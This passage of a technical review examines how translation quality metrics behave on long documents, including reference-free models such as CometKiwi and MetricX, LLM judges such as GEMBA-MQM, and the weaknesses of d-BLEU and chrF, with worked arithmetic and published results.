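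Rei and colleagues first trained COMETKIWI, a reference-free metric, on 657,000 rated translations with their references, then fine-tuned it on source and translation alone. Including references in the first stage improved results for several language pairs, so part of the metric's accuracy comes from references. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) later raised its correlation with human ratings by up to 0.10.

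Two of the three encoders in the 2022 study, XLM-R and InfoXLM, accept at most 512 tokens for the source and translation combined, or roughly 180 words of each. To score a chapter, a program has to cut it into pieces, score each piece, and average the scores, which assumes that a chapter is as good as its average paragraph.

### A language model fine-tuned to give a score: MetricX

*MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest version of mT5, a text-generating model with 13 billion parameters. For QE, the input is the source and the translation, each with a label in front of it. The score is the number that the network computes for one fixed token at the first step of its output, so the model never writes out a score as text. Training again minimizes the squared difference between the score and human ratings.

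The ratings come in two kinds. Plain scores from 0 to 100 exist for nearly 50 language pairs, but most come from non-experts, who each use the scale differently. For the first stage of training, Juraska and colleagues therefore subtracted each rater's average and divided by that rater's standard deviation. For the second stage they used MQM ratings, which come from professionals but covered only four language pairs. Using only MQM ratings in that stage soon made the results for other languages worse, so they added one plain rating for every four MQM ratings.

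Ratings of real systems also contain few disastrous translations. The artificial examples in the training data make up for this. Each has a fixed MQM score: 25 for an empty string, for example, and 5 to 25 for a translation with part of the text removed. Juraska and colleagues tested how often the metric scored an intact translation above a damaged one:

| Damage | Trained on MQM ratings only in stage two | Plain ratings and artificial examples added |
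| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty translation | 51.4% | 97.3% |
| Fluent but unrelated text | 81.0% | 98.7% |
| Part of the text missing | 68.8% | 96.3% |
| Text repeated | 87.6% | 99.4% |

These figures are for the model with a reference, and the QE results followed similar trends. Without the additions, the metric did no better than chance at telling a translation from an empty string. A metric of this kind therefore depends on its developers to anticipate the errors that will appear in the translations it scores.

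Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, replaced mT5 with Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They converted it from a text generator into an encoder, averaged all the token vectors instead of keeping only the first, and fed the average to a small scoring network. The design is now close to CometKiwi's, except that Gemma 3 supports inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They also included the names of the two languages in the input and, where it matters, the dialect, so that the metric does not mistake a translation between dialects for untranslated text.

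The 2025 version also removes the upper limit on the penalty. Earlier versions capped it at 25, the maximum for a segment under the original MQM rules, so two long passages with 6 and 12 major errors both got 25 instead of 30 and 60. The artificial examples are still capped at 25, so an empty translation of a long passage counts as better than a complete one with six major errors. Juraska and colleagues consider this a small discrepancy because most of the artificial examples are single sentences. It could matter more for anyone using the metric to find missing text in a chapter.

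### A prompted judge that lists errors: GEMBA-MQM

The first version of GEMBA, an LLM judge introduced in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), asked a GPT model for a score without giving it examples. *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) changed the prompt so that GPT-4 lists the errors and a program calculates the score from them.

The prompt gives the model the role of a translation annotator, supplies the source and the translation, and lists the types of error to look for, such as omission, grammar or wrong terminology. It defines a critical error as one that prevents the reader from understanding the text, a major error as one that disrupts the flow but leaves the meaning recoverable, and a minor error as one that does neither. It then gives the same three worked examples for every language pair. AutoMQM, the similar method in *The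 Devil is in the Errors*, took its examples from human annotations, which restricted its tests to two language pairs. The usual weights are 25 for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one.

Junczys-Dowmunt (2025), in *GEMBA-MQM V2*, gives a worked case. The source is a newspaper headline:

Siso's depictions of land, water center new gallery exhibition

It means that an artist's pictures of land and water are the focus of a new exhibition. One system's German translation was:

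Sisos Darstellungen von Land, Wasserzentrum neuer Galerie

In English this is roughly "Siso's depictions of land, water center of new gallery". The system mistook "center" for a noun and left out the exhibition. GPT-4.1 mini marked both errors as critical, so the penalty is 25 + 25 = 50 and the score is −50.

Junczys-Dowmunt ran the same prompt on the same headline ten times:

| Runs | Critical | Major | Minor | Score |
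| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −55 |
| 2, 5, 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −11 |
| 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −6 |

Most of this variation comes from the severity labels, because changing one error from major to critical deducts another 20 points. Freitag and colleagues, who adapted MQM for human ratings at WMT, left out the critical category because they expected raters to disagree about the boundary between major and critical errors. Under their weights, the two errors from the first run would deduct 10 points.

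GEMBA V2 combines the ten runs. It first discards scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here removes the −55. It sorts the remaining nine from best to worst and gives them the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/9:

weighted sum = 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) + 11 × (1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) + 50 × 1/9 = 24.04

weighted average = 24.04 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9) = 24.04 / 2.83 = 8.50

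The final score is −8.50, compared with about −17 for the plain average of all ten runs. The weighting favors the milder judgments because LLMs tend to report errors that aren't there, but keeping only the mildest run would miss real errors that the model finds only in some runs. The method takes ten requests per segment.

Kocmi and Federmann's early prompt included a category for local conventions, such as date and currency formats, and GPT marked false errors under it. For example, it marked an error in a correct translation from Czech that gave an admission price in euros, presumably because the Czech Republic does not use the euro. Across 15 languages, 32% of all marked errors fell into this category. When the researchers deleted it from the prompt, the model reported about half of those errors under other headings and dropped the rest. The errors a model reports therefore depend partly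 on the categories listed in the prompt.

The same prompt can also give different results when a company changes the model behind it. Junczys-Dowmunt got good results from GPT-4o in December 2024 but could not reproduce them in May 2025 without going back to an older, frozen version of the model.

GEMBA V2 includes the whole source document in the prompt but only one segment of the translation at a time. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, split the work into three requests to GPT-4.1 mini. The model checks a segment's accuracy against the source in one request, its fluency without the source in another, and the consistency of names and terms across the whole translated document in the third. It rates each error from 1 to 4, and the score is the negative sum of the ratings. The document-wide check changed about a tenth of the segment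 scores but hardly affected the ranking of systems.

Scoring a translation by summing its errors makes sense only if the marked errors are real, the weights reflect how much each error bothers a reader, and the errors add up. When these sums are averaged over a test set, one critical error can count as much as 25 minor ones. Junczys-Dowmunt suspects that this is why GEMBA V2 did better at scoring segments than whole systems.

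### Small open models as judges: CompactQE

Companies may not be allowed to send confidential documents to an outside AI provider, and a model they run themselves cannot change without notice. Guttmann and colleagues designed CompactQE for companies that run their own models. They tested three open models: EuroLLM with 9 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 27 billion and Qwen3-VL with 30 billion. They adapted the prompt from GEMBA V2, but the model gives a score from 1 to 100 directly and lists the errors separately, so the score doesn't use severity weights. The prompt contains one paragraph at a time and no other context, so that the model can run on a graphics card with at most 32 gigabytes of memory.

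The test used WMT's 2025 data for Czech–German, English–Italian and English–Ukrainian, with 18 to 20 systems per pair and about 200 paragraphs per system. The standard for comparison was the average of two human ESA scores. The table gives averages over the three language pairs, using Soft Pairwise Accuracy for systems and the tie-adjusted pairwise accuracy for segments:

| Judge | Systems | Segments |
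| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, same prompt | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| GEMBA V2 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| COMET-22 (with a reference, two pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| MetricX-25, QE version | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| CometKiwi | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| One human rater against the other | 0.71 | 0.56 |

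The two larger open models ranked systems nearly as well as GEMBA V2 but were much worse than the trained metrics at ranking translations of a single paragraph. Guttmann and colleagues point out that all their judges agreed with the human scores on systems more closely than the two raters agreed with each other. This comparison somewhat favors the models because it uses the average of two raters, which is less noisy than one rater's scores.

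The error lists were much less reliable than the rankings. For Czech–German, Qwen3-VL marked 44,099 errors, or more than nine per paragraph. The researchers filtered out half of them because they quoted words that did not appear in the translation or repeated an error already listed under another severity. Character overlap with the human marks on that pair was about 10% for Gemma 3 and 18% for Gemini 3 Flash, while two human raters agree with each other at only 30 to 37%. False marks do little harm to a system ranking if the model makes them at a similar rate for every system, but an editor using the list to correct a book would waste a lot of time on them.

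The WMT organizers seem to have reached a similar view of small models. Their 2026 findings are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", according to the reference list of *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models.

### Whether the judge can read both languages

A reference-based metric can work with the target language alone, but all the QE designs also need a model that handles the source language well, and how well the models do this varies greatly. When Agrawal and colleagues scored translations from English into Gujarati, which was missing from their evaluator's training data, the correlation with human ratings was 0.400, less than half the average. CometKiwi's best combination of models had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.87 for Romanian–English and 0.38 for English–Japanese. When MetricX moved from mT5 to Gemma 3, its segment-level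 accuracy as a QE metric rose from 53.0% to 57.2% for Japanese–Chinese but only from 52.6% to 55.0% for English–German. Juraska and colleagues attribute the larger gain to Gemma's better handling of Japanese, Chinese or both.

Rei and colleagues found that just 500 rated examples of a new language pair improved CometKiwi's results for that pair without harming the others. For Pashto–English, one version's correlation rose from 0.623 to 0.650.

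The smallest languages lack even rated translations. Garland and Berger had none for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, so they took 2,000 segments of Northern Sámi text and damaged half of them with random omissions, stray words and punctuation errors. A judge that can find this damage may still miss a fluent mistranslation, and Garland and Berger say the test is nowhere near equivalent to real data.

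Even a judge that handles both languages may favor certain kinds of translation. Across the language pairs of WMT's 2026 test, FACET gave machine translations corrected by humans the best average rank, 1.3. Translations that humans wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, behind GPT-5.5 at 4.6 and several other systems. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge may reward polished work over first drafts, or favor translations that stay close to the structure of the source. They had no human ratings to decide between these explanations. If the second is right, QE has the same bias toward literal translation that Freitag and colleagues found in ordinary references.

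## Does word overlap still track quality in a long text?

The BLEU formula shows how much each kind of error lowers a long document's score. A translation identical to a 1,000-word reference, made up of 50 sentences of 20 words each, scores 100. Assume for now that no word or phrase recurs by chance, so that an n-gram matches only where it should. d-BLEU then counts 1,000 single words, 999 pairs, 998 triples and 997 four-word sequences.

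### What errors cost in a 1,000-word document

Suppose a program shuffles the 50 sentences so that none of them still follows its proper predecessor. Each sentence keeps its 20 words, 19 pairs, 18 triples and 17 runs of four. The document loses only the n-grams that crossed from one sentence into the next:

| n | Matches | n-grams in output | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.000 |
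| 2 | 950 | 999 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 900 | 998 | 0.902 |
| 4 | 850 | 997 | 0.853 |

The product of the four precisions is 0.731, and its fourth root is 0.925. The length has not changed, so there is no brevity penalty. The d-BLEU score is therefore 92.5, even though nobody could follow the text.

A wrong pronoun in the middle of a sentence breaks one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams. The precisions become 999/1000, 997/999, 995/998 and 993/997, and the score falls from 100 to 99.75. Thirty such errors, spaced so that no 4-gram contains two of them, lower d-BLEU to 92.4. The shuffled document therefore scores as well as a document in the right order with 30 wrong words.

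Correcting a pronoun raises BLEU even less in practice, because real systems often score between 25 and 50 and many of the n-grams around the pronoun fail to match anyway. Herold and Ney (2023), in *Improving Long Context Document-Level Machine Translation*, compared a system that translated subtitles one sentence at a time with one that had up to 1,000 tokens of context. For each of 12,000 English sentences, they tested whether the system scored the correct German translation above two versions in which a pronoun has the wrong gender. The extra context raised accuracy from 45.8% to 83.1%, but BLEU only rose from 29.7 to 29.9. When the systems translated these sentences themselves, the extra context also raised the F1 score for pronouns (a combination of precision and recall) from 40.3 to 64.6.

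Suppose a translation matches its 1,000-word reference exactly but stops 100 words early. All four n-gram precisions are still 1, but the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 1000/900) = 0.895, so d-BLEU is 89.5. If the same translation also opens with 100 invented words, it is 1,000 words long again and the penalty disappears. The invented words lower all four precisions to about 0.90, so d-BLEU is 90.0, half a point higher than with the omission alone.

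d-BLEU can also score inconsistent terminology above consistent terminology. A German contract might use "Auftragnehmer" 30 times, and the reference translates it as "contractor" each time. One system always writes "supplier", which is also acceptable. It loses 30 single-word matches and the longer n-grams around them, and scores 92.4. Another system switches among three terms, so a reader may wonder whether they refer to three different parties. Because it uses "contractor" 20 times, it loses only 10 single-word matches and scores 97.5. Some newer metrics, such as the one in *TermJudge* (2026), judge the terms instead of counting matches.

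The same calculation for chrF depends on word length. If every word has five letters, the document has 5,000 characters once SacreBLEU has removed the spaces. Shuffling the sentences destroys 49 pairs of characters, 98 triples and so on up to 245 runs of six. The precisions for lengths one to six are 1.000, 0.990, 0.980, 0.971, 0.961 and 0.951, and recall is the same, so chrF is 97.5. It falls less than d-BLEU because six characters are only slightly longer than a word, so a smaller share of the n-grams cross a sentence boundary.

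| Change to a perfect translation | d-BLEU | chrF on the whole document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sentences in random order | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| One wrong pronoun | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Last 100 words missing | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| 100 invented words at the start | 90.9 | 98.0 |
| Both of the last two | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Another term, used consistently 30 times | 92.4 | 95.5 |
| Three terms, 20 of 30 matching | 97.5 | 98.5 |

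chrF does put the translation with both faults below the one with only an omission. But it weights recall so heavily that 100 invented words cost only two points, less than half the price of the consistent "supplier".

Word overlap gives a tense or linking word that depends on an earlier sentence no more weight than any other word. *BLONDE* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) has an example from a web novel in Chinese, whose verbs do not mark tense. The reference has "yet this was the first time they were meeting with each other". One system wrote "This is the first time they meet with each other", which has the wrong tense for the story and drops "yet". Another wrote "However, that was the first time they met", which has neither fault. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, BLEU is 32.2 for the first and 31.4 for the second, because the first shares "with each other" with the reference. Eight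 professional translators found an error that depended on context in 71.9% of the machine-translated sentences from such novels.

### Chance matches and the clipping rule

Assuming that nothing recurs by chance makes the metrics look stricter than they are. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of English words and appears at random. Two unrelated 20-word sentences would each contain it 1.2 times on average and share 0.63 matches after clipping. Comparing 50 such pairs sentence by sentence would therefore count about 32 of the 60 occurrences as matches. Comparing the two texts as single strings of 1,000 words would count about 56.

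d-BLEU applies clipping to the whole document, so if the reference uses "he" 12 times, the output can use it 12 times anywhere and get full credit for the single word. A translation that calls a woman "he" in the first paragraph, and in the last paragraph uses a man's name where the reference has "he", loses nothing for the wrong pronoun at n = 1. It still loses the longer n-grams around the error, though common ones such as "he was" may find a match elsewhere.

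BLEU has some protection against chance matches because it multiplies its precisions. Two unrelated documents may share most of their common words, but they share hardly any four-word sequences, so the geometric mean stays low. chrF takes the arithmetic mean of its six precisions. In 5,000 characters of English, nearly every individual letter matches one in any other English text of that length, which can add as much as 16.7 points (one sixth of 100) even if no longer sequence matches. Pairs and triples of letters add more. Good and bad translations therefore differ by less than the scale suggests, although a baseline that is the same for every system does not change the ranking.

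### Why not compare sentence by sentence?

Standard BLEU counts n-gram matches only within each segment, so shuffling the document's sentences would pair every sentence with the wrong reference. The score would be zero, assuming no chance matches.

Harmless changes can sharply lower BLEU when it is computed from paired segments. Suppose a system translates the same 50 sentences perfectly but joins the tenth and eleventh with a semicolon, leaving 49 segments. If a program pairs them with the reference in order, the first nine match completely and the tenth matches half of its words. Every later segment is paired with the wrong sentence and matches nothing. BLEU is 20.0, while d-BLEU would still be 100 or nearly 100, depending on how it counts the semicolon.

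Systems that translate many sentences at once often move the sentence boundaries. Herold and Ney found that their systems sometimes lost sentence alignment when translating a long block in one pass, and that this lowered BLEU. On news, the system that simply took in 1,000 tokens of text scored 29.5, compared with 32.8 for the sentence-by-sentence system. Part of that gap may come from misalignment rather than worse translation.

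One remedy is to make the translation system keep the sentence boundaries. In *LOONG*, Wang and colleagues number the source sentences, insert separators, and tell the model to preserve both. If the output does not line up, the program cuts the passage in half and tries again, down to single sentences if necessary. This guarantees an alignment but discourages the model from merging or dividing sentences where a human translator might. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) instead aligns the output with the source after translation. Most papers on long texts avoid the problem by reporting d-BLEU, which is barely sensitive to sentence order.

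### Whole documents against small chunks

The arithmetic shows that BLEU could mislead. In *Fine-Grained and Multi-Dimensional Metrics for Document-Level Machine Translation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to find out whether it does so for real systems. The paper's original title included the phrase "BLEU Turns a Blind Eye".

They tested five small language models that had learned to follow instructions but had seen very few long documents in training: four versions of Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. Each model translated WMT's 2022 test set from English into German and Chinese, and from each of those languages into English. In one condition, the model received one, two or three sentences at a time, and a program joined the results. In the other, it translated each document in a single pass. They computed BLEU on the whole text of each document, then averaged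 the scores, giving every document equal weight.

Chunks of three sentences scored higher than the single pass in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and language direction, but the average gap was only about half a point of BLEU.

Sun and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge 70 documents per direction. It rated the fluency of the output from 1 to 5 without any other text. In separate requests it compared the output with the reference and listed errors of content, of vocabulary across sentences (lexical cohesion) and of pronouns and connecting words (grammatical cohesion). The instructions for content errors told it to accept different wording if the meaning was the same. These are the averages over the five models for the two directions between English and Chinese:

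| | English–Chinese, three sentences | English–Chinese, whole document | Chinese–English, three sentences | Chinese–English, whole document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 33.5 | 30.5 | 20.7 | 21.1 |
| Fluency (1–5) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 4.15 | 4.35 |
| Content errors | 5.21 | 4.82 | 3.51 | 3.17 |
| Lexical cohesion errors | 2.48 | 2.45 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| Grammatical cohesion errors | 1.54 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

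For translation into Chinese, BLEU favored the chunked translations by three points, while the judge preferred the whole-document translations, especially for fluency. For translation into English, BLEU and the judge agreed on all five models. BLEU and the judge's fluency and content scores all favored the whole-document translations for four models and the chunked translations for the fifth. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the original title, that BLEU can favor the worse method and clearly did so for translation into Chinese.

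The paper's best example is a report on a tea fair in the Chinese province of Hunan. The three-sentence version used "Hunan" correctly in some places, but elsewhere translated the two characters of the name literally, producing "Lake South Red Tea" and "Lake Red Source". The single-pass version wrote "Hunan" throughout. BLEU was 11.88 points higher for the three-sentence version.

Two features of the design limit conclusions about long texts. The documents were short, averaging 225 tokens, or a few paragraphs. The check on GPT-4 as a judge was also weak. People saw its assessments and answered yes or no to whether they agreed, which they did in 94 to 98% of cases. People tend to go along with a plausible explanation, so this is much easier to achieve than agreement between independent ratings.

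Sun and colleagues also found a technical fault in d-BLEU. One model repeated a wrong token many times near the end of a German–English translation. d-BLEU pools its counts over all documents, so the repetitions, which added n-grams without adding matches, lowered the score for the entire test set. The model scored 16.58, compared with about 30 when it translated two or three sentences at a time. Averaging over documents limits the damage to one document, and the model's averaged score was 28.65. Averaging is safer, but the affected document still scores near zero even though most of its translation was accurate.

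### A halved score and a narrow preference among readers

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation*, report a far larger disagreement. Their system, TransAgents, imitates a translation company, using copies of GPT-4-Turbo in the roles of senior editor, junior editor, translator, localization specialist and proofreader. The editors first write guidelines for the book, including a glossary, a summary and notes on its tone. The others then translate each chapter, adapt it for English readers and correct it, while the editors comment on their work.

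The test set was 240 chapters of Chinese web novels, averaging 1,404 English words each, with two reference translations. To compute d-BLEU, Wu and colleagues joined all the chapters into a single document of about 337,000 words, so a common phrase from one novel can match a phrase in another. They also had an LLM judge, GPT-4o, score each chapter from 0 to 100 without a reference.

| Translation | d-BLEU | LLM judge |
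| --- | --- | --- |
| First reference (human) | – | 85.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, used directly | 47.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o, used directly | 46.3 | 87.1 |
| TransAgents after translation | 28.8 | 86.4 |
| TransAgents after localization | 25.5 | 87.3 |
| TransAgents after proofreading | 25.0 | 87.7 |

d-BLEU almost halved, while the judge's score rose a little at every step. To find out what readers thought, Wu and colleagues divided the chapters into passages of about 150 words and paid people in the United States to choose between two versions. At least five usable answers per pair went to a majority vote. TransAgents won 55.6% of the comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo and 52.1% of those with the human reference.

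Readers preferred the TransAgents version only narrowly. Judging from the percentages for the separate genres, there were probably about 250 pairs. With that many, chance could move a result by six points either way, and neither win rate would be clearly above 50%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale up to 1, was only 0.11 for the comparison with GPT-4-Turbo and 0.17 for the one with the reference. The win rate against GPT-4-Turbo also varied by genre, from 77.8% for fantasy romance to 39.1% for science fiction. Readers may have been choosing a style they liked. Still, the study shows that they did not find the TransAgents version anything like half as good.

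The readers also could not see the Chinese, so they could not tell what was missing. In one passage, TransAgents cut most of a conversation in which a man tells a small boy that he wants him as a son. Two professional translators who did see the source for one chapter admired TransAgents's expressive English, and one remarked on the omissions. Omissions lower d-BLEU too. If GPT-4-Turbo's version was about as long as the references, the brevity penalty alone could explain the drop from 47.8 to 25.0 only if TransAgents had left out 39% of the text. Smaller omissions would explain part of the drop, and different wording the rest.

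Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by having GPT-4o rewrite translations of Chinese–English test sentences with entirely different vocabulary but the same meaning. The reference's BLEU score fell from 100, its score against itself, to 12.5, while its score from CometKiwi, the QE model, stayed at 82.7. GPT-4o's own translations fell from 29.4 to 11.5 in BLEU and from 84.9 to 82.8 in CometKiwi. An accurate translation can therefore get a low BLEU score, but a low score isn't meaningless, since a bad translation would get one too.

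On 200 short English texts translated into Chinese, TransAgents scored 29.3 on d-BLEU, against 42.7 for GPT-4-Turbo. This time CometKiwi also rated it lower, at 75.5 against 79.3. The agents had too little text to judge the style and rewrote too freely. For example, they turned the headline "Adapt the old, accommodate the new to solve issue" into a Chinese sentence meaning "Inheritance and innovation are equally important to meet contemporary challenges". d-BLEU fell sharply in both tests, so no one could have told from that score alone which test had the worse translations.

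### Newer systems

String metrics look better in tests from 2026 that compare several different models to find which translates best. Tan and colleagues had nine models translate the literary texts from WMT's 2024 test into several languages, once sentence by sentence and once in documents of up to about 2,000 words. Their reference-free judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Judge, by sentence | Judge, by document | d-BLEU, by sentence | d-BLEU, by document |
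| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.4 | 90.0 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.5 | 85.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.4 | 83.0 | 32.0 | 34.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.9 | 74.2 | 32.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.3 | 72.7 | 33.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.7 | 70.5 | 30.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.9 | 64.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.1 | 64.4 | 31.0 | 30.7 |

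For the document translations, d-BLEU and the judge rank 31 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order, a Kendall's tau of 0.72. Both place the same four models above the other five. But the judge scored all nine models higher when they translated whole documents, by 8.5 points on average. d-BLEU rose for five models and fell for four, with an average gain of 0.6, so it would have given a developer almost no help in choosing between the two methods.

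When the judge and d-BLEU disagree, the judge is not necessarily right. Professional translators rated four of these models' document translations on the full test set, using a normalized MQM scale. They gave DeepSeek-V3 45.6, GPT-5.2 44.8, Qwen3-235B 41.8 and GPT-OSS-120B 19.1. d-BLEU ranks the models in the same order, whereas the judge put GPT-5.2 more than four points ahead of DeepSeek-V3. The top two human scores are too close for this to be strong evidence, but d-BLEU matched the human ratings at least as well as the judge did. The translators did not rate the sentence-by-sentence versions, so the finding that document translation is better rests on the judge alone. It also conflicts with the human preferences that Alabi and colleagues recorded for African languages.

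Kim and colleagues provide human ratings for nine systems that translated English news, social media posts and fiction into Korean. When raters could see the whole document, chrF's ranking of the systems correlated with theirs at a tau of 0.67. The tau was 0.56 for MetricX-24, which also uses the reference, and 0.78 for the LLM judge GEMBA V2.

However, chrF was better at separating the strong systems from the weak ones than at ordering the systems within each group. It ranked all five of the systems that humans rated highest above the other four, which accounts for 20 of the 36 pairs, but it ordered only 10 of the remaining 16 pairs correctly. For instance, it ranked Claude 4 second, while the raters put it fifth. Some of the pairs it got wrong had nearly equal human scores (GPT-4.1 and one rival were 0.05 points apart), so no metric should be expected to order them all correctly. Still,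 a buyer who has already ruled out the weak systems needs to compare systems within the top group.

Kim and colleagues also assembled documents from segments translated by different systems, so that the style and terms change from one paragraph to the next. chrF differed by only 0.02 points between the mixed and coherent documents, and d-BLEU was 0.28 points higher for the mixed ones, a difference too small to mean anything. This fits the contract example, since a consistent system doesn't score higher for its consistency when the reference is by yet another translator.

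### BLEU as a rough check

Researchers who defend d-BLEU for long translations usually argue that it takes little compute to check for gross errors this way, and that a significance test can show which differences to take seriously. Few now defend it as a complete measure of a long translation.

The first half of this defense holds for large losses but is less useful for smaller ones. A system that translates only half of a chapter will score low whatever its style. But leaving out 10% of the text would reduce a d-BLEU of 35 to 31.3, and the nine models in Tan and colleagues' test scored between 30.4 and 37.2 on complete documents. A score of 31.3 could therefore come from a good model that dropped a tenth of the text or from a weaker model that translated all of it. The ratio of output length to reference length, which SacreBLEU prints beside the score, separates these two cases much better.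 Neither the score nor the ratio will show an omission if the system has invented as much text as it left out.

The check works best when a developer compares two versions of the same system, because their wording is likely to be similar and a sudden drop in score probably means something broke, as happened with the repeated token. When a change is meant to alter the wording, as each step of TransAgents was, a drop no longer indicates a fault.

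Significance tests do not help with this. The usual test for BLEU, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws sentences or documents at random from the test set, with replacement, and recomputes the score to see how much it varies. Wu and colleagues give standard deviations of 2.6 for GPT-4-Turbo's d-BLEU and 2.4 for that of TransAgents. If the two scores varied independently, the standard deviation of their difference would be √(2.6² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.5. The actual difference is 22.8, more than six times as large, so a significance test would almost certainly rank TransAgents as worse, even though readers slightly preferred it.

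The contract gives a similar result. Suppose the 30 uses of "Auftragnehmer" are in 30 different sentences. The translation that always writes "supplier" then matches the reference less well than the wavering one in 20 sentences and better in none. If each of the 20 were equally likely to go either way, the chance of losing all of them would be about one in a million. The test correctly indicates that the difference is not due to which sentences happened to be in the sample. But all 20 losses come from one word choice by the person who wrote the reference, and resampling the sentences cannot show what would have happened if that person had preferred "supplier". To find out, an evaluator would have to vary the reference translators as well as the sentences.

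## Can a metric detect incoherence and inconsistent terminology?

In the contract example, a program could catch the inconsistent terminology without a reference by counting how many English terms the translation uses for "Auftragnehmer". Most failures of coherence are harder to count, because each sentence can be a correct translation by itself and wrong only in context.

### What a single sentence leaves open

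| Phenomenon | Source | Correct on its own | What decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pronoun | It is heavy. | Er / Sie / Es ist schwer. | Whether "it" is a table (der Tisch), a lamp (die Lampe) or a book (das Buch) |
| Dropped subject | Llegó tarde. | He / She / It arrived late. | Who or what the text is about |
| Formality | Are you coming? | Kommst du? / Kommen Sie? | How the two speakers address each other elsewhere |
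| Tense | 他是老师。 | He is / was a teacher. | Whether the story is set in the past |
| Word sense | 你在看什么? | What are you watching / looking at? | The reply, for example "The Avengers" |
| Name | 小乔 | Qiao / Xiao Qiao | The form used so far |
| Term | dataset | jeu de données / ensemble de données | The term used so far |

Professional translators who examined machine-translated web novels for Jiang and colleagues found such errors very common. Of 2,632 sentences, 43.3% had an inconsistent name, 38.7% a tense that did not fit the story, and 17.3% an error with a pronoun omitted in the Chinese. Errors visible in the sentence alone, at 51.3%, were rarer than errors that depended on context. Chinese fiction is an extreme case, and the systems predated today's LLMs.

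### Contrastive test sets

A contrastive test set can check whether a system uses context without having it translate anything. The set contains source passages, each with a correct translation and one or more copies of that translation, each with a single error that only the context reveals. A program looks up the probability the system assigns to each version and counts how often the correct one has the highest probability.

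Bawden and colleagues published a small hand-written test set for English to French in 2018. In one example, "It's a little steeper than I was expecting" needs the French for "more expensive" after a question about a price, and the French for a steep slope after a question about someone's feet. Each sentence appears in two contexts that call for opposite answers, so a system that ignores context gets exactly half of them right. The same year, Müller and colleagues built a much larger set from subtitles, in which "it" becomes the German "er", "sie" and "es" equally often. Herold and Ney later used this set for their pronoun test. In 2019, Voita and colleagues published an English to Russian set that tests formality, repeated names and ellipsis (words that one language omits and the other must supply).

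A system can pass such a test and still write a different translation. Suppose that after "The table is new", a system gives "Er ist schwer" a probability of 0.02, "Sie ist schwer" 0.01 and "Das ist schwer" 0.30. It passes because it gives "er" a higher probability than "sie", but when it translates, it will write "Das ist schwer", which many readers would take to mean "That is difficult". Herold and Ney's system with long context also scored lower on the pronouns it wrote than on the contrastive test.

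The test also fixes the translation of the noun that the pronoun refers to. If the test uses "das Auto" for "car", the correct pronoun is "es", but a system that would have written "der Wagen" needs "er" in its own text.

Jiang and colleagues add that researchers have to build a new set for each language pair and often for each kind of text. Evaluators also need the system's probabilities, which many commercial products do not provide. A publisher cannot judge a finished translation of a novel from the system's score on subtitles.

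### BlonDe: counting what depends on context

BlonDe, the metric that Jiang and colleagues designed to fill this gap, scores the text a system wrote. It compares the output with a reference, but it matches grammatical and discourse features as well as words. It uses four categories:

- names of people, places and so on
- verb forms, under seven labels such as "past tense"
- pronouns, sorted into masculine, feminine, neuter and "they"
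- linking words, sorted by function, such as contrast or cause

Software labels the names, verbs and linking words, while a simple word list is enough for the pronouns.

The web novel passage with "yet this was the first time they were meeting" shows how BlonDe counts pronouns. In its last sentence, a woman called Qiao jumps up "as soon as she saw him". The reference has two feminine pronouns and one masculine in that sentence. One system calls her "Joe" and writes "he saw him, and he quickly stands up", with three masculine pronouns. For each feature, BlonDe credits the smaller of the reference's and the system's counts, here one masculine and no feminine.

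It then adds up the credits over all sentences and divides the total by the number of pronouns in the output for precision, and by the number in the reference for recall. Over the four sentences of the passage, this system gets 3 out of 5 for both, and the other system gets 5 out of 5. The other system also gets full credit for its linking words, because its "However" and the reference's "yet" both mark a contrast. The system that wrote "Joe" used no linking words and gets no credit for them.

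BlonDe takes the geometric mean of the precisions across categories, does the same for recall, and combines the two:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)^(1/K)

R = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_K)^(1/K)

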